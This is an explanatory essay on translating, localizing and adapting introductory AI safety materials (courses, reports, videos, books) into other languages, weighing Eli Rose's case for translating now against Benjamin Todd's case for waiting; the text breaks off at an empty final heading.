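# Translating and adapting introductory AI safety materials for people who do not read English

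## Which materials exist in other languages, and what localizing them involves

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. The field includes technical research, such as work on alignment, the attempt to make a system's goals match what people want from it. It also includes governance, meaning the laws, standards and treaties that might restrain developers and states. Most of the first introductions to the field were in English.

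People new to AI safety start with different materials. Some take a course with weekly discussion groups from BlueDot Impact, which says it has trained over 5,000 professionals since 2022. Some look up a question on AISafety.info, a site of short answers founded by the British video maker Robert Miles. Many watch explainer videos, either Miles's own or the cartoons of Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that began in 2021. Others read an essay that a friend has sent them, such as AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. A few read a book, such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which covers AI among other threats to humanity's survival. Officials are more likely to start with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

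People who do not read English depend on four kinds of work, all of which are often called "translation". The four differ considerably in cost and in who can do them.

### One course week, four ways

In an imagined example, a group in Osaka wants to run a Japanese version of an English course week on AI regulation. The English week, which is the source text, has an essay on the European Union's AI Act, a diagram of who reports what to whom, a ten-minute video, a quiz, an exercise in which participants write to their elected representative, and questions for a two-hour discussion. It would fit into BlueDot's governance course, which, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track*, covers AI risks, compute governance (control over the computing power that AI needs), international coordination and regulation.

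Translation changes the language but keeps the examples and the argument. The participant in Osaka now reads in Japanese about the duties that EU law places on developers. The exercise still has her write to her representative in the Japanese Diet about a European law, which the Diet cannot change.

Localization makes the whole course work in the learner's language, including the video subtitles, quiz questions and answer key, menus, search, sign-up emails and links. It doesn't change the argument each week makes. Links are difficult when the source has no official translation. The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, but Japanese isn't one of them, so a Japanese localizer must either find an unofficial translation of the EU AI Act that she trusts or send readers to the English text.

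Adaptation changes examples, laws, exercises, order or advice to fit the new audience. Here the adapter might replace the EU Act with Japan's 2025 AI law, which sets no fines. A discussion question about how large a fine would deter a developer then no longer fits, and a better one is whether official guidance without fines changes what companies do. The letter becomes a submission to a public consultation.

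A local original has no source text. For example, a law lecturer in Osaka might write a week of course material in Japanese, starting with who pays when a factory robot injures a worker and reaching the most advanced AI systems only at the end. Even if she had read every English course on the subject, nobody could compare her week line by line with an English one.

Translation, adaptation and original local writing can overlap in practice. *Running versions of BlueDot Impact's courses*, BlueDot's 2026 terms for local groups, includes a sample announcement in which a college society adapts the material without translating it, following the BlueDot curriculum with discussions "adapted for our university setting". On 4 April 2025, a day after the AI 2027 scenario came out, the Chinese outlet New Intelligence Era (新智元) ran its own article on it under a headline that begins "Doomsday Timeline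 is Here!" *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* collects this and similar pieces, and notes that the writers seemed to work directly from the English. A local article can therefore bring an English argument to readers within a day, but it can also change the tone. The AI Futures Project presents its scenario as an attempt at accurate prediction and says it is not an exhortation.

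### From permission to publication

An essay is the simplest thing to translate, and its steps recur in every other format.

Translators first need permission, and the difficulty of getting it varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is published under the Open Government Licence, a British public licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and republish a text as long as they credit it. A translator of the AI 2027 scenario has more people to deal with. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, four people wrote the content, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style, and three people from Lightcone Infrastructure built the website. The project can presumably permit a translation of the text, but reproducing the original web page would also require the builders' help.

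Rose Reader's *Democratising access to the world's best ideas* offers *Something Big Is Happening*, Matt Shumer's February 2026 essay about AI, in 13 languages, including English and two languages of Borneo, Iban and Kadazan Dusun. The page's maker credits Shumer and promises to take the text down if it causes a problem. Publishing before settling permission is fast, but a study group relying on such a text could suddenly lose its reading.

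Next, a careful team settles its terms. "Safety" is hard to translate into French because both *sûreté* and *sécurité* are defensible. French aviation uses *sécurité* for the prevention of accidents and *sûreté* for protection against attack, while French nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for the prevention of accidents. The official French summary of the 2025 international report, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), has *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in its running header, so a reader may look for a distinction that the writers did not make.

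"Alignment" is harder to translate. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude translated the word into Russian as *vyravnivanie*, roughly "levelling", although the Russian Wikipedia uses *soglasovanie*, which is closer to "coordination". Claude kept the English word in Dutch and German, and in Danish it seemed to switch between the English word and a Danish term. The post's author judged most of the other languages fairly reasonable but was unsure about several, so the trial is only a spot check of quality. Even a reader who knows little Danish, however, can see a term change partway through a text. A glossary, which is a fixed list of technical terms and their chosen equivalents, prevents such changes, and the author suggested that a human-made one might help.

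Translating even one term for a glossary can take effort. Effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing the most good through evidence and reasoning, produced or funded much early AI safety outreach. Its main discussion site, the EA Forum, has a *Translation* page that collects posts on the subject. On 1 June 2022, a contributor there offered €250 for a German equivalent of "longtermism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. By the end of the month, the same person had surveyed Germans on the candidates.

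Then someone drafts the translation, or a machine drafts it and a human corrects the draft, which translators call post-editing. A second reader who knows the field should check the result. Diagrams come next, and inexperienced teams tend to forget them. The AI 2027 page, for example, has panels of figures beside its text, with labels such as "peak power" and "cost of ownership". If such labels are part of an image, the translator needs the original file or has to redraw the image. For Arabic, which runs from right to left, she may also have to mirror the layout. Finally, the team publishes the translation where readers will find it, with a title people would search for, a link to the source and the date of the version it translated.

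Long reports go through the same steps, and their length usually forces a choice about how much to translate. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first full international report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in English on 29 January 2025. By 18 February, it had executive summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, but the body was still in English. Together with English, these are the official languages of the United Nations, which suits a document for governments but leaves out German, Hindi, Japanese and Portuguese. DSIT's interim edition from 2024, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, also had translated summaries.

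Translating the script is the easy part of localizing a video. Writer, the pseudonymous scriptwriter of Rational Animations, said in a 2021 post that a first grant was paying for the animator's equipment, six months' salary and a narrator. A dubbed edition needs a new narrator for each language, a new sound mix, and a script that fits the length of every shot. Subtitles cost far less. A commenter on Writer's post pointed out that YouTube can align a pasted script with the speech. A translator can keep those timings and replace the lines, shortening any that viewers wouldn't have time to read. Words inside the animation stay in English unless the animators share their project files. The channel's owner can add new subtitles or an audio track to the original video, but an outside group must start a separate channel with no audience.

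YouTube can also machine-translate captions for many videos when a viewer asks. Nobody at the channel has chosen the terms or checked the translation, so these captions aren't a localized edition.

A team can translate a question-and-answer site one answer at a time, starting with the most-read. But answers link to other answers, so readers of a half-translated site keep landing on English pages. Search must also recognize questions as people phrase them in the new language, which may differ from how a translator would render the English questions.

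Courses include nearly all of these materials and also involve people. BlueDot reduces the work somewhat because, under the terms in *Running versions of BlueDot Impact's courses*, local groups get copies of the discussion documents and may reuse almost all of BlueDot's software. But other people wrote many of the readings in a typical curriculum, and permission to reuse the discussion documents doesn't cover those, so a single week can require five permission requests. Quizzes need care because their wrong answers have to be plausible, and an answer that relies on confusing two English words may not be plausible in Korean. Someone also needs to try out the exercises.

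The course also needs discussion facilitators who know both the subject and its vocabulary in the group's language. Some guides for facilitators exist, such as those that accompany the French-made open-source textbook used in *AI Safety Courses*, a program from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. CeSIA lists Paperclip Minimizers, a Russian-speaking group, among those that have completed a course with the textbook. Its members talk in Russian but may have read the textbook in another language. A group can read in English and discuss in its own language, which is inexpensive but leaves the facilitator to do much of the translating aloud.

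It can be hard to tell from outside how much of a translated course is actually in the target language. Between December 2022 and January 2023, EA Italy posted several dozen readings and exercises for an introductory EA course on the EA Forum, including a group on AI risk. The forum's reading times help indicate which readings were translated in full. The Italian version of an essay on why modern deep learning could make alignment hard is listed at 16 minutes, and one on forecasts of AI's arrival at 11, which is consistent with full translations. The entry for a Vox article on AI as a threat to humanity is listed at one minute and links to vox.com, so it appears to be an Italian title with a link to the English article. EA Italy labels its page of further reading on AI risk *materiali in inglese* ("materials in English"). EA Japan posted many of the same readings in July and August 2023,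 but nearly every Japanese entry shows one or two minutes, so reading times don't help there. This is probably because the forum counts words by the spaces between them, and Japanese has none.

Books differ from other materials because a publisher usually holds the translation rights. In June 2020, a contributor named Cullen asked on the EA Forum whether the movement should buy distribution rights to its foundational books. *The Precipice* has been translated both formally and unofficially. Anna Stadlerova wrote up her experience of translating it into Czech in 2022, and in June 2023 another contributor shared a Spanish translation, marked as unofficial, through Google Drive. Authors who want to move faster can put translated companion material online, as was done for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

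### Keeping a version current

A finished essay seldom changes, and when it does the change tends to be small. On 22 November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a short parenthesis to the opening of its scenario, explaining that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), that their median estimates were somewhat later, and where to find their newer forecasts. The addition matters because it corrects a common misreading. A translator who had already finished the essay could add it in ten minutes, but would first have to notice that the original had changed.

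A curriculum is different because its readings can keep changing. Suppose a course has eight weeks with five readings each, and its designers replace a fifth of them twice a year. These numbers are invented, but plausible for a field that moves this fast. Translators would then have to translate 16 new readings a year into each language, 40% of the original job. Each new reading also affects the quiz, the discussion questions, the facilitator's notes, and perhaps the order of the week. Sometimes the course itself changes. A team that had translated the governance track Longterm Wiki describes would find that the sample announcement in BlueDot's 2026 terms advertises a course called AGI Strategy.

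Code.org, an American non-profit that makes computing courses for schools, has met this problem at a much larger scale. *Explore CodeAI in Your Language* lists 32 supported languages and regional variants, and announces that the CS Fundamentals course will no longer be offered in some others, including Albanian, Catalan, Malay and Urdu. Code.org's stated reasons are consistent quality and "faster updates across the platform", though budgets may also have played a part. Every extra language adds work to each revision, and a volunteer team with no staff struggles with that work sooner, even with only one language.

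Essays can still go out of date. The Italian essay on forecasts of AI's arrival is a version of one that Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, published in 2021, so even a faithful translation reports what experts thought five years ago. Links go out of date too. DSIT has since marked its 2025 report page as withdrawn and sent readers to the report's own website, so any translated course that pointed to the Arabic or Chinese summary there needs a new link. A date at the top of a translation helps a little, because it tells readers which version they have.

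### What is on offer in 2026

The table gives the status of the best-known introductions and includes some smaller projects that show how a format works in practice. "Unconfirmed" means there is no firm evidence of an official edition in another language, though one may exist.

| Format | Example | Languages besides English | Degree of change | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official report | International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish | Translation of the executive summary only | DSIT page withdrawn; report moved to its own site |
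| Official report | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Unconfirmed | None confirmed | Licence permits translation |
| Scenario essay | AI 2027 | Chinese, unofficial | Full machine translation | Official editions unconfirmed |
| Essay | *Something Big Is Happening*, on Rose Reader | 12, including Chinese, Hindi, Iban and Tamil | Machine translation with human review, by the site's account | Online |
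| Course | BlueDot Impact | Unconfirmed | Local groups may run their own versions | Active in English |
| Course | EA Italy's introductory course | Italian | Translation, with some readings left in English | Posted 2022–23; later updates unconfirmed |
| Course | EA Japan's introductory course | Japanese | Translation | Posted 2023; later updates unconfirmed |
| Question-and-answer site | AISafety.info | Unconfirmed | None confirmed | Online in English |
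| Video | Rational Animations | Unconfirmed | Automatic captions excluded | English channel; other editions unconfirmed |
| Video | Robert Miles | Unconfirmed | Automatic captions excluded | English channel; other editions unconfirmed |
| Book | *The Precipice* | Czech; Spanish, unofficial; Japanese, chapters 2 and 5 | Translation | Current availability unconfirmed |
| News article | New Intelligence Era on AI 2027 | Chinese | Local original | Published April 2025 |

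*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found only one full Chinese translation of AI 2027. The translation's publisher attributed it to Google's Gemini 2.5, and it had 105 views at the time. In a March 2026 copy of its team page, the AI Futures Project credits dozens of reviewers by name but no translators.

The confirmed entries are mostly finished texts. The rows for video and question-and-answer sites, where casual newcomers may well start, contain the least, and the translated courses date from 2022 and 2023. People disagree about whether and how to fill these gaps. Open Philanthropy, the large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, favored translating without delay, and in August 2022 Eli Rose advertised on the EA Forum for bilingual people to translate web content on AI safety and related subjects from English into other languages. The Spanish-language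 repositories of the translation team Tlön reflect the same approach. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in 2018 against rushing to translate effective altruism, and those who share his caution would wait or let newcomers rely on English. Others would adapt the material or write it locally, as Simon Ruiz-Martinez urged for Spanish in a January 2023 post. Some would use machine translation, as the maker of Rose Reader already does, with GPT-5.2 producing drafts and human reviewers checking them.

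## The case for translating the best English material now

Eli Rose's *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (August 2022), an advertisement posted by Open Philanthropy, included a case for translation. Rose's team tried to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. He pointed out that much of the best writing on those subjects existed only in English or a few other world languages, which greatly limited how many people it could reach. He saw translation as an unusually concrete way to help, and one that people could do from home on their own schedule.

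Translating a text can help it reach more people, but it is harder to show that a bilingual person should spend a month translating rather than doing something else. Rose wouldn't say in general whether translation is better than running a local group or organizing events, because that depends partly on the person. He was more confident about the advantages of translating over writing something new, and he gave three reasons.

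### Why translate when you could write

Translating is easier than writing. Someone who could never have written a good essay on AI risk may still be able to translate one well into French, and so benefit from the skill of the field's best writers. When commenters objected that speaking two languages doesn't make anyone a translator, Rose stood by his title, partly because of a small internal trial in Portuguese. He replied that a translation had to convey the ideas accurately but didn't have to read as if it were originally written in the new language. He thought the work was urgent, and a literary standard would slow it down. Much of the case for translating now therefore depends on accepting less polished text in order to have it sooner.

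The translator can also pick works that have already found readers. An author doesn't know in advance whether an essay will do so, but a translator working five years later can check, and choose the best one in ten or one in a hundred. Rose chose his priorities partly by how much attention works had received and partly by a survey of which works people said had influenced them. His list included the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, an AI governance curriculum, Robert Miles's videos and Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, along with general works on effective altruism and rationality.

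This point is stronger for some works than for others. The survey respondents had presumably already joined a largely English-speaking movement, so their answers are a poor guide to what would persuade a reader in Hanoi. Texts about AI also go out of date in the time it takes to build up a record. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, also on the list, was published in 1972 and has dated little, but the two AI curricula were forerunners of BlueDot's courses, which have changed a good deal.

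The last reason is that a translation may make more difference than another essay in English. An English reader who misses one essay on AI risk will probably come across another, but a Vietnamese reader in 2022 might not have. If she read a translation and took up the subject, the translator could therefore claim more of the credit. Economists and effective altruists call what would have happened otherwise the counterfactual. Rose was open to most languages with over five million speakers and named 13 he was keen on, including French, Spanish, Persian and Arabic. By March 2023, he especially wanted translations into Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, because few people had applied to translate into them.

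How much credit a translation deserves varies from place to place. One Brazilian contributor to the EA Forum reported that most of the effective altruists they knew in Brazil had found the movement through the original English sources, often while studying abroad, and that the Portuguese material had mainly helped these people connect. A Chinese-language outlet can cover an English text within a day, as happened with AI 2027. A translation published months later gives readers a more accurate account of something they may have already heard about, which is useful but deserves less credit than introducing them to it.

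### The translator as a small copy of the author

Rose combined these reasons in one example. Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, spent hours writing the essay *On Caring*, which gained readers over the years and influenced some of them. Rose knew of no French version. Anyone who translated it would spend fewer hours than Soares did and have some fraction of his readership and influence.

Suppose an English essay took 40 hours to write and gained 20,000 readers. Suppose also that a French translation takes 10 hours, including checking, and gains 2,000 readers, or 200 for each hour of work.

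Suppose the translator had instead written her own French essays, at 40 hours each. One in ten does as well as the translation, with 2,000 readers, and the other nine get 100 each. Her average is 290 readers per essay, or about seven per hour. Translating the proven essay therefore brings in almost 28 times as many readers per hour. A factor of four comes from the time saved, and a factor of about seven from knowing which essay to pick. If she had to choose among essays that came out last week, she wouldn't yet know which would do well, so only the factor of four would remain.

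It also matters how many readers would otherwise have missed the idea. Suppose that this is true of only 10% of the English readers but 50% of the French readers. The table lists these people as "new readers" and shows how their number changes when each assumption is varied one at a time.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Hours | Readers | New readers | New readers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
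| English original | 40 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| French translation on a popular site | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| French translation on a page with almost no visitors | 10 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| French translation, plus 10 hours of distribution | 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| French translation on a popular site, counting only people who could work in English | 10 | 400 | 40 | 4 |

In the second row, the translator does better per hour than the author of a successful essay. Rose said the picture might make translation sound like an "unbelievably good use of time", and he named two things the picture leaves out.

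One is distribution, because a translation doesn't find readers by itself, and its advantage disappears on a page with almost no visitors. The fourth row suggests that if 10 hours of writing to newsletters, choosing titles that people search for and getting links from established sites can raise the readership from 50 to 2,000, those hours are worth far more than the 10 spent translating. A funder who believed this would routinely pay for distribution. Yet when Open Philanthropy stopped making part-time translation grants in November 2023 and asked for full-time teams instead, it described distribution by the applicant as ideal but not necessary.

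The other is that readers may be unable to go further after an introduction. In a technical field, most of the texts they would read next are in English. Rose acknowledged that people who don't speak English found it harder to get involved in effective altruism, partly because of where its jobs and events were. In *Translations*, an account of work in Portuguese, Jose Oliveira (2022) asked whether somebody who speaks only Portuguese could become an AI expert, and how much a small team would have to translate to make that possible without neglecting everything else.

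The last row of the table shows how much this could matter. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 French readers speak English well enough to work in it. They probably read English websites too, so suppose only 10% of them, as with the English readers, would otherwise have missed the idea. That gives 40 new readers who could take an English-speaking job. The other 960 new readers can't easily do so, and their lack of English is also the main reason the translation made such a difference to them. The extra credit and the deduction for the language barrier therefore come largely from the same readers, so it is a mistake to count the credit in full and treat the deduction as small.

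Whether this defeats the argument depends on what the readers are meant to do. If the aim is to recruit researchers for laboratories in London or San Francisco, four an hour compares poorly with the author's 50. If the aim is to influence policy, the 960 count, because a French official who drafts rules for AI companies works in French, as do the journalists and voters who might influence her. Rose's team was mainly trying to get people working on catastrophic risks, which includes policy work outside the English-speaking world. The case for translating seems stronger for that work than for technical research.

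Data on the effects of translation would help. A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered delaying its funding for some randomly chosen languages by a year or two and comparing the results. Rose thought this unsuitable because the delay would have serious drawbacks, there were few languages to compare, and their communities differed in many other ways. He was probably right that the results of such a small experiment would have been hard to interpret. But the program went on to make around 40 grants without a comparison of this kind, so if a language later has a thriving community, we can't conclude that translation was the cause.

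In reply to Benjamin Todd's warning against rushing, Rose agreed that some languages required political caution but saw no reason to keep delaying translations into French, Spanish or Japanese.

### Being found, and answering the newspapers

The contributor who offered €250 for a German equivalent of "longtermism" was also running a German translation project, with Open Philanthropy funding and about ten hours of work a week. In September 2022, three months into the project, the contributor described it on the EA Forum and gave reasons for it that don't depend on recruiting researchers.

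People usually browse the web in their own language. Someone in Germany who is curious about pandemics or AI may never see an English page on the subject, but could find a German one and discover effective altruism through it. German texts also help local groups, because people read faster in their first language, familiar examples may make an idea feel less foreign, and people with weak English can take part.

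The organizer's favorite reason for translating was the press coverage. In 2022, people who searched the German web for "longtermism" found two articles in major newspapers that portrayed the idea as remote from reality and potentially dangerous, but no explanation from its supporters. The project therefore translated an introduction to longtermism and an FAQ on common misunderstandings.

This argument can hold even if a translation has very few readers. A German introduction that only 50 people open would still be worth having if one of them is writing an article for a national newspaper. But German journalists on that beat can generally read an English FAQ, so the translation may mainly help people who have just read the article and want to check it. The organizer didn't claim that good texts would guarantee good coverage. Good texts can correct a misreading, but they are unlikely to change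 the mind of a critic who understands longtermism and still thinks it dangerous. The example also comes from longtermism, so someone would have to run the same search for AI safety to know whether the gap exists there.

The organizer thought the press argument was the most promising and that the arguments from discovery and from helping local groups needed more evidence. A brief look at German search data suggested that people hardly ever searched for phrases such as "doing good with your career" or "most important problems", but the check didn't include "AI risk", the most relevant phrase here. The organizer also believed that the most valuable work in effective altruism requires strong English, and suspected that people who have it are more likely to browse in English anyway, but had no data on how Germans divide their reading between the two languages. The organizer also looked for studies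 showing that people understand more in their first language, but found none. Most educated Germans speak English fairly well, so any such advantage may matter more in France or Japan.

The project also shows why a translator needs judgement as well as a list of successes. For most topics, the organizer chose the introductions by 80,000 Hours. On climate change, however, the organizer instead chose a report from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. The 80,000 Hours article argues that climate change matters less than some other long-term problems, which the organizer thought was true but more likely to scare Germans off than to attract them.

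The organizer wrote this account before any of the texts was online, so we can't learn from it whether any of the hopes came true. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* dates a German version of its AI profile, "Preventing an AI-related catastrophe", to March 2023. The project had translated an 80,000 Hours article on AI risk the year before. If this is the same text, German readers waited about six months for a finished translation.

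### Tlön's collection

Tlön, which its director Pablo Stafforini calls a small organization, has made the fullest attempt to put Rose's argument into practice. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant to translate and distribute content on AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism, according to Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

Stafforini announced Tlön's Spanish site, Altruismo Eficaz, on 11 March 2025, after a trial period. By the team's count, it had over 650,000 words of translations at launch, about as much as seven ordinary novels. That figure doesn't measure how many people had read any of it. The texts included the *EA Handbook*, the standard introductory course in effective altruism, and dozens of other well-known essays. The site also had hundreds of mostly short entries from the EA Forum's wiki and a short biography of every author.

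Translating essays one at a time can leave Spanish readers without an explanation of unfamiliar ideas that English readers could look up. The wiki entries on Tlön's site solve this problem. Each article has one or more tags, and each tag leads to an entry that explains the concept and helps the reader find other articles about it.

Tlön also replaces every reference in the English original with a unique key, which the site uses to generate the full citation. The site can then display the cited text's details, including the abstract, in Spanish, and it automatically switches the citation to a Spanish translation when one exists. This takes more work than copying the English footnotes, but fewer links send readers back to English as the collection grows. Thousands of the citations also have AI-generated summaries.

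Every page also has an audio version, which readers can play on the site or through Apple Podcasts and Spotify. Martin Wullich, a popular Argentine voice actor, narrates some of the articles, including Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, but AI voices read most of them. Tlön tried five text-to-speech services and preferred ElevenLabs, although it cost roughly ten times as much as the runner-up, Microsoft Azure, which mispronounced certain Spanish words. Images and formulas are hard to read aloud, so Tlön often uses AI to describe the images and put the mathematics into words. The site separates explanatory notes from bibliographic ones, and the narrator reads only the explanatory notes. Tlön had used human narrators before but decided they were no longer worth the extra money and organization, especially since it expected the AI voices to keep improving.

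The collection is fairly broad for an introduction to AI safety. The site's podcast, Altruismo Eficaz, has an article on technical ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously and another on the kinds of work in AI governance. But it also has articles on biosecurity, forecasting, and why campaigns for farm animals do best when they target suppliers.

There is no published count of how many of the words concern AI, but the *Handbook* allows a rough estimate for one part of the collection. EA Italy's version of that course on the EA Forum has about 80 entries, including exercises and optional readings, and judging by their titles, only eight are mainly about AI. If the Spanish version has a similar mix, about a tenth of its entries are about AI. The share could be higher or lower among the other essays and the wiki entries. Either way, a newcomer who wants a course in AI safety would have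 to pick the relevant pieces out of a much larger library on doing good.

At the launch, Tlön planned to add two to four Spanish articles a month. It would give priority to recent work, such as posts recommended by the editors of the EA Forum or LessWrong, and try to publish translations within a week of the English. This strategy differs from Rose's because it keeps the collection current but leaves little time to see how readers respond to a post before translating it. That seems sensible for writing about AI. At the planned rate, the site would have gained between 22 and 44 articles by February 2026, though it isn't clear how closely Tlön kept to the plan.

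Tlön then expanded beyond Spanish. In March 2025, it was adapting its software to handle any language and named Arabic, French, Italian, Korean and Japanese as likely additions. By February 2026, according to a stored copy of its home page, it offered its core repository in five languages (Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Turkish) and was preparing versions in Arabic, Chinese, French and Serbian. The copy doesn't give the size of each version, so the four newer ones may be much smaller than the Spanish one. It also mentions a database of existing translations called EA International. Translators had needed something like it for years. Rose had made a shared spreadsheet to help them coordinate, but warned in September 2022 that it was very incomplete.

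The works Tlön was preparing focused more on AI than the *Handbook* does. Tlön was translating the appendices to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into Italian, Russian and Spanish. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of the book's authors work, expected the book's online supplement to reach between 150,000 and 300,000 words. If this supplement is what Tlön means by the appendices, it would make the original Spanish collection between a quarter and a half larger, and nearly all the added text would be about AI. Tlön was also preparing AI 2027 in Spanish, French and Italian. The English version had come out ten months earlier, and a scenario about the next few years becomes less useful each month it waits for translation.

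## The case for waiting, or for relying on English

Some people who want AI safety to spread beyond English would still hold off on translating introductory materials. One worry is that a bad first translation does lasting damage. A separate argument is that anyone who does serious work in the field must read English anyway, so translations are mostly wasted. Better translations would ease the first concern but not the second.

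### Todd's warning about first impressions

The best-known case for delay is Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). He argued that most translation should wait, and for longer the more the target language, culture and politics differed from those of English-speaking countries. He considered French relatively safe, though probably still worth delaying, and thought Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest. Todd had spent a year researching effective altruism and China, had lived in China for almost a year, and spoke basic Chinese.

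His main premise was that first impressions are hard to reverse, which he called "lock in". In 2018, many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about taking a well-paid job and giving the money away, although its staff had said many times that this usually isn't the best option. Old websites and news articles stay online for years, so a movement that enters a new language with the wrong message may spend years correcting it.

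Getting the message right is also hard. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded both foreign and like a political ideology. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game Resident Evil. Examples may need to change too. Todd suggested that a Chinese writer might replace a quote from Peter Singer with one from Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for all people around 400 BC. Few people knew both the ideas and the language well enough to make such choices. Todd also thought some English introductions were out of date, so translating them would spread views that the movement no longer held.

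Todd also believed that mass media oversimplify complex ideas. He pointed readers to *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, which distinguishes ways of spreading ideas by how much nuance is likely to survive. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, had become skeptical of press coverage for the same reason. Todd preferred a few committed people to many who had only heard of the ideas. He reasoned that someone who puts in ten times the effort and works ten times as effectively has a hundred times the impact.

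He proposed instead starting with friends, bilingual members of the movement and their contacts, and then holding small talks for promising groups. Once there were about 100 people, they could start writing materials and testing them on each other. They would publish only after a lot of testing, preferably as books or podcasts.

One obvious objection is that nobody will join if there is nothing to read. Todd replied that, in a recent survey of the movement, more people had joined through personal referral than by any other route, and comparatively few through the media. But a commenter asked whether this was only because there had been so little coverage. *EA will likely get more attention soon*, written on behalf of staff at several of the movement's organizations, reports that most had done little or nothing to seek coverage for several years. The survey is therefore little evidence of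 how many people the press could bring in.

### A Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*

In October 2020, a user of the forum LessWrong asked, "Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*?" Stuart Russell's 2019 book explains why advanced AI might be hard to control and how to design it differently. China was investing heavily in AI, so the user thought its researchers should be able to read the book easily, but wondered whether the most influential ones already knew enough English.

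One reply quoted Todd at length and said his points about effective altruism "apply just as strongly to EA-style AI safety". It also quoted his advice that written materials, if used at all, should be books, academic articles or podcasts for a niche audience. *Human Compatible* is a book, so even by Todd's standards it was one of the safer things to translate.

Another reply suggested that someone who wanted a Chinese edition might persuade a local publisher to produce one by promising to buy 1,000 copies. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research center, then reported that the Chinese publisher CITIC had brought out an edition the month before. Commercial publishers have no reason to follow a movement's advice, and those elsewhere didn't wait either. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021) lists a Ukrainian edition from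 2020 and Turkish, Korean and Japanese editions from 2021, although Todd had wanted Japanese to be among the last languages.

The Chinese edition seems to have been well received. A research analyst at Concordia, which promotes safe AI development with a focus on China, discussed it in a February 2022 talk quoted in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* (2022). The analyst said it was endorsed by Huang Tiejun, who sits on a committee advising on national AI policy, and by the chair of the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading laboratory. But Huang had co-written an article that drew on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited other Western works on AI risk, so he may not have needed the translation to learn the arguments. The analyst added that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on topics such as robustness rather than on how to specify an AI's goals, which is closer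 to Russell's concern.

A well-received book is only weak evidence against Todd's view, because he was mainly worried about popular articles and websites. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a later forum post, similarly welcomes the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* but advises against broad outreach that loses the nuance.

### Replies to Todd

In a comment on Todd's essay, David Moss objected that most of its reasons were against publicity rather than translation, since a small group could use translated texts without advertising them. Todd answered that in practice people who translate materials also share them widely, but Moss knew several group leaders who wanted texts only for their own members. Moss also pointed out that concern about distorting ideas can be a reason to translate, since people who write their own versions may stray further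 from the original.

The strongest support for Todd came from Germany. Jonas Vollmer, who led the EA Foundation there and in Switzerland, said that its early mistakes had been hard to correct. Many people thought the movement was only about donating, and media articles often quoted Singer's views on infanticide. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because Todd had complained that English speakers had the same misunderstanding about donating. But Vollmer noted that the German translations included two introductory books and little of the more advanced material. A team that translates only the simplest texts may give readers a simplified picture of the field.

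The Czech experience was more encouraging. An organizer named Jan said that a new group could put a very short message in the mass media, translate a few articles, and explain the rest at conferences and similar events. He said the Czech press coverage had been reasonably accurate, with one exception. Todd replied that the group had partly followed his own plan, because its founders already knew the English-language movement well. Jan was more worried that people like these founders, who could also do research, found companies or move abroad, might lose interest if told to spend years building connections first. Even one conference in Oxford would have cost him more than a month's disposable income from his academic job.

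Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but warned that meeting people in person has risks too. Missionary friends had told Wang that, about ten years earlier, Chinese police closely monitored their activities and limited gatherings to fewer than 20 people. These are old anecdotes about religion, but they suggest that in China a private meeting may sometimes be riskier than a published book.

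Rose thought the political risk was much lower in most languages. His 2022 list of favorites included Japanese, Russian and Arabic, three of the four languages that Todd had wanted to put off longest. Chinese wasn't on the list, though Rose didn't mean it to rule out other languages.

By then, Todd had become more favorable to expansion. In a January 2022 comment, he said he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and that the movement was now better placed to enter new languages. He still wanted to build a capable native-language team first and then invest heavily in it, and wished there were more up-to-date introductions to translate.

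### What waiting would gain in 2026

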